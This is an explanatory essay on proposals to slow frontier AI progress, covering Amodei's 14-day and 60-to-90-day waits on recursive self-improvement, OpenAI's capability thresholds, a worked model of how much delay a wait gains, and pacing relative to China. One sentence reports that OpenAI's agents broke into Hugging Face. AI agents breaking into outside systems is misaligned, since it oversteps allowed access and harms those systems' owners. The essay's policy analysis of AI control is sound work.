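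Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They also think the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. They wrote this in a version dated 2 June 2026, about six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in weakens the evidence that continued scaling has been harmless, though it does not show that a pause in 2023 would have been right.

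### The rules proposed in November 2026

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the passage where he describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI companies have for years used models to write code that filters data. At the other, a model would build its successor without human involvement, and the successor would do the same. Amodei thinks models may soon be able to do this, and that it would be dangerous for any company to allow it.

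Between these extremes, he would bar companies for perhaps 60 to 90 days from using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic's voluntary version lasts 14 days, though The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it could get longer over time.

Amodei also wants capability thresholds, which Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* as blocking the training or deployment of models that lack matching gains in safety and security. Under a separate proposal, government agencies or licensed testers could block releases and internal training. All these rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

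OpenAI's proposal of the same day would also make progress past each threshold depend on sufficient safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people's own abilities grow. The proposal built on a 22 November essay in which, Anews reports, Jakub Pachocki asked developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on the monitoring improvements they would need before crossing each threshold.

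| Proposed rule | Development | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Slows it slightly, by withholding the new model's help | Restricted for research on capabilities only | Not affected |
| Amodei's legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Slows it more, at every frontier developer | Restricted in the same way | Not affected |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | Can block training | Depends on whether "deployment" includes it | Can block it |
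| OpenAI's capability thresholds | Blocks progress until safeguards are sufficient | Not specified | Not specified |

Neither waiting period would delay a new model's public release. If Anthropic released a model during its own 14-day waiting period, other developers could use it in their research before Anthropic did.

A regulator could set an adaptive speed limit by requiring both evidence and a minimum wait at each level. A fixed wait alone limits speed but doesn't adjust to what people have learned unless the agency lengthens it. A threshold alone responds to evidence but sets no minimum time, so a developer that quickly produced convincing evidence could move on before any slow-acting harm had appeared.

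### How much time would a wait gain?

A waiting period delays the next model by less than its own length, because researchers can carry on working with the previous one. Suppose the new model makes research *a* times as fast as the old one, and the wait lasts *w* days. In that time, researchers with the old model do what would have taken them w/a days with the new one. If the next model is still unfinished when the wait ends, its total delay is

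w − w/a = w(1 − 1/a)

The table uses invented figures for the speed-up and for the normal time between models.

| Speed-up from the new model (a) | Time to the next model without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 120 days | 125 days | 150 days |
| 10 times | 10 days | 23 days | 91 days |

A short wait hardly changes the pace when AI is mainly an assistant, as METR found it to be at Anthropic, but a 90-day wait makes the cycle about nine times as long when AI does nearly all the research. The legal wait would therefore mainly slow the runaway process that Amodei fears.

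It would do much less about the acceleration already under way. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety group CivAI called the proposed waits "too fast", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. He thinks the industry could still get dangerously close to full self-improvement and that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. The first row of the table supports him.

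Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, calculated that if six more generations of models separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the loss of human control, six 14-day waits would gain 84 days. He called his assumptions optimistic because they include no progress during the waits. With a speed-up of 1.5 times, the six waits would gain only 28 days. Häggström also objects that Amodei will adopt the longer wait only if competitors do. He thinks someone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever others do.

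Because safety work is exempt from the wait, Anthropic's safety researchers can use the newest model 14 days before its capabilities researchers can. That could help the safety researchers more than the same delay for everyone would, provided the company classifies the work honestly. It also resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's case in which people use a delay to find remedies.

### Thresholds without numbers

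OpenAI's thresholds could slow development for much longer than a 90-day wait, or not at all. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit would be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen if they didn't. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning technology, called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

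Any cap on capability needs a way to measure it. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", but giving a model better software for managing its memory does not change the model's perplexity. GPT-6 Astra got its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 through such software. A company could stay within a perplexity limit and still make its system considerably more capable.

Others doubt that anyone could run such a system, whatever the measure. According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that scientists and regulators cannot reliably determine a model's future dangers. If so, judging models one by one would let companies continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". This objection also applies to the adaptive speed limit, which depends on the regulator's evidence. If that evidence cannot distinguish safe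 systems from dangerous ones, the limit has to be low enough to be safe without the evidence.

Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, reports a similar difficulty from a more optimistic researcher. Boaz Barak of OpenAI hopes that monitoring and well-behaved AI systems can keep people in control. By Mowshowitz's account, this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set or implement one. Two weeks before the November proposals, Leicht's *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) argued that "pacing" is popular because AI is moving so fast, but that nobody knows what it means or how to put it into practice. If people do not work out the mechanisms now, he wrote, politicians will adopt a flawed version later.

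David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science advisers, objects to the threshold Anthropic wants for AI rules. According to the Korean news site OhmyNews, he says the company's lobbyists want the rules to cover models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, although frontier models now use about 10^27. That threshold would cover much smaller companies, and perhaps firms that only adapt an open-weight model. Sacks calls this regulatory capture, in which large companies use regulation to hold back competitors. He is criticizing the lobbying; the essay would limit the rules to developers near the frontier. But a fixed threshold does go out of date. The EU chose 10^25 for its strictest duties in 2023, when few models had reached it.

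### Slowing down with rivals outside the rule

How long a country can slow its developers depends on what foreign developers do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. They learn from American models' answers, from methods that others have shown to work, and from leaked or published ideas, so they would have less to copy if American developers slowed down.

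ChinaTalk distinguishes slowing the growth of capabilities from delaying public release. Limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research slow capabilities, and would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding finished models back from the public for longer does not slow capabilities and might preserve or even widen the lead, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. A country could therefore lengthen the time between general releases without losing much of its lead, though ordinary users would have to wait and people would learn less from use.

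Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks domestic limits would still be far too short. His group, the AI Futures Project, believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. It wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, then try to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, the group thinks American developers should resume as slowly as they could without losing. This rule is also adaptive, but the speed depends on a rival's behaviour as well as the technology.

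Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a simpler rule in September. Their bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's terms, the permanent ban is a cap that never rises. It would be the best choice only if no obtainable evidence could ever justify the risk. Sanders and Casar may well believe that about systems nobody can control, but Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that people might learn otherwise.

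Companies would try to influence the details of any government rule that covered them. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but expects Anthropic to oppose strong legislation in practice, as he thinks it has done before. To test this, he suggests that someone draft the strong federal bill Amodei's essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports the bill.
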